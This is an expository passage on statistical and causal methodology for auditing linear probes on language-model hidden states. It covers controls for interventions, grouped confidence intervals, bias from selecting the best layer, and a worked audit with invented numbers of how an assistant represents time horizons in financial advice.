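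As a control, an intervention needs random directions that change the hidden state about as much as the tested direction does. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so using more is better. Harding also suggests measuring how much the intervention changes the readings of probes for other properties, and running it on examples where the target and its confounds don't vary together.

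High probe accuracy cannot replace this test. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two models in which probes were almost perfect at every layer. Intervening along a single direction had the intended selective effect in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL neither one direction nor several produced it.

An ablation without effect is weaker evidence than it seems. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a minimal example. A hidden state contains the same number twice,

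H = (X, X)

and the rest of the model uses only the second copy. A probe on the first copy reads X perfectly, but changing that copy does nothing. The model still uses X, so the experiment rules out only the use of that particular copy.

A successful intervention can also mislead, so it helps to compare it with a control that changes only the output. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states along three different directions for refusal, which were between 50° and 81° apart. On questions the model had previously answered wrongly, all three directions made most answers begin like refusals, typically with "As", but only about a third of the answers were refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same word, without changing its hidden states, produced refusals at the same rate. The directions therefore seem to control how the answer opens, and there is little evidence that they change the model's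 estimate of what it knows.

Researchers can use development data to choose the layer, the pooling rule, the threshold and the comparison that will decide whether the probe reads real internal structure. They run the final test only after fixing all four. If a disappointing result leads them to choose a different layer, the final test set has become development data, and they need a new test set for the next claim.

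### Intervals, layers and labels

Test examples about the same person or from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand of them may contain much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that allows for such groups:

SE²(grouped) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of examples, sᵢ is the score on example i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different examples from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a grouped standard error three times as large as the ordinary one.

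If every group has m examples and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the ordinary standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a probe is right on 78% of 1,000 prompts, made from 50 templates with 20 prompts each. If the prompts are treated as independent, the standard error is 1.3 points and the 95% interval runs from 75% to 81%. If correctness has a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between prompts from the same template, the standard error is 2.6 times larger and the interval runs from 71% to 85%. This correction doesn't apply directly to AUROC, but one can resample whole templates with replacement and recompute the score each time. Retraining the probe with new random seeds doesn't measure this uncertainty, because the templates stay the same.

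Researchers should test a probe and its baseline on the same examples and report a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. Examples that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so the difference is usually less noisy than it would be if the scores were independent. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

Choosing the best layer inflates the score. With 100 positive and 100 negative test cases, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.041. The best of 29 independent useless probes would average about 0.58. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. If the 29 layers behaved like five independent ones, the best score would average about 0.55.

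Researchers can correct for picking the best layer by choosing it on development data, or by repeating the whole search many times with shuffled labels and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled ones. Noël applied a version of this to published scores for the testing directions. Directions with randomly flipped labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published values when he also took the best layer for each. He also found that resampling the test items moved the best layer across a median of 26% of the network. A claim about where a model stores something therefore needs scores from every layer, not only the best one.

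No statistical method can separate a label from a confound when the two are the same variable. Regressing out the confound then reduces any probe to chance, as in Sahoo and colleagues' study of reasoning types. Baselines have the same problem. When Kazei trained a probe to tell questions about the past from post-cutoff ones, a baseline given the question's category was right every time, because the category was the label. He rightly left that baseline out of the comparison.

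Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, show what data would make such a correction informative. They studied how a reward model, which scores other models' answers, rated pieces of code. They determined whether the code was correct by running it, and they edited only the comments, so they knew the edits didn't affect correctness. Regressing out surface features reduced the effect of comments by about 0.12 but changed the difference between correct and faulty code by less than 0.01. On ordinary data without such edits, the correction lowered overall agreement with the labels in every setting where it had improved agreement on a selected subset. For a probe whose label coincides with a dataset, the equivalent is to collect both classes from each dataset. Without such data, it is indeterminate whether the hidden states represent the labelled property or the dataset,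 as Harding says of properties that can't be separated.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know whether an assistant considers near or distant consequences when it gives financial advice. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicts whether the user's decision concerns a period shorter or longer than a year. Each test set has 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 templates that were not in the training data. Both classes are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The developer chose the layer and threshold using other data.

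The probe is 97% accurate on financial prompts. The prediction claim holds, but only for new templates from the same source. The other two claims are unresolved because words such as "mortgage" and "tomorrow" could explain the accuracy.

A classifier that counts words is 91% accurate on the same prompts. Suppose both are right on 900 prompts, the probe alone on 70, the classifier alone on 10, and neither on 20. If the differences between the probe and the classifier have a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the probe's six-point lead has an interval of about three to nine points. The prediction claim is unaffected, but it matters less because a much simpler tool does nearly as well. The encoding claim loses most of its apparent support, since only the six-point lead still favors it, and a better text classifier might remove that lead.

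The developer then writes matched pairs. One prompt reads "The loan is due in two months and the review is in twenty years. Help me plan for the loan." The other swaps the two periods. Both contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words scores 50%. The probe is right on 78%, with the interval of 71% to 85% calculated above. This supports a narrower version of the encoding claim, that the hidden states contain information about the horizon that word counts can't provide. A text classifier that takes word order into account could still learn to connect "loan" with the nearest period, so the developer should run one on the pairs before ruling out an explanation based on the text alone.

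On medical prompts, the old probe's accuracy is 60%. The threshold could be the cause if all the scores have shifted by the same amount. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, 60% accuracy at the best threshold corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. An AUROC of 0.90 would mean that moving the threshold could restore much of the accuracy. The measured AUROC is 0.64, so a new threshold would not help. The prediction claim fails for medical advice, though it still holds for financial advice.

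A new probe, fitted to some medical templates and tested on others, reaches 80%. The hidden states on medical prompts therefore still contain something that predicts the horizon, and the old probe was misaligned with it. This result supports the prediction claim for the new probe only. The encoding claim may still hold for medical prompts, but the developer has not yet tested it there with a text baseline or matched pairs. The claim that a single direction represents time horizons across subjects requires uniformity, and it has failed for the old probe.

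To test the use claim, the developer asks the assistant to choose between two investments. Changing the stated horizon from months to decades changes its choice on 70% of prompts, so the horizon affects the output. Removing the original probe's direction changes the choice on 4% of financial prompts, which is within the 2% to 6% range for removing random directions that alter the activations by a similar amount. The use claim therefore has no support.

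That result doesn't refute the use claim. A new probe trained on the hidden states after the ablation still reaches 75% on the matched pairs, so the ablation left most of the readable information about the horizon in place. A stronger test would remove everything linear probes can read about the horizon, both at the tokens that state the periods and at the last token, and check that other properties survive. Swapping the component between the two prompts of a matched pair would be better still. If the assistant then chose the investment that suits the other horizon, and swaps along random directions didn't change its choice, that would be the first real evidence for the use claim.
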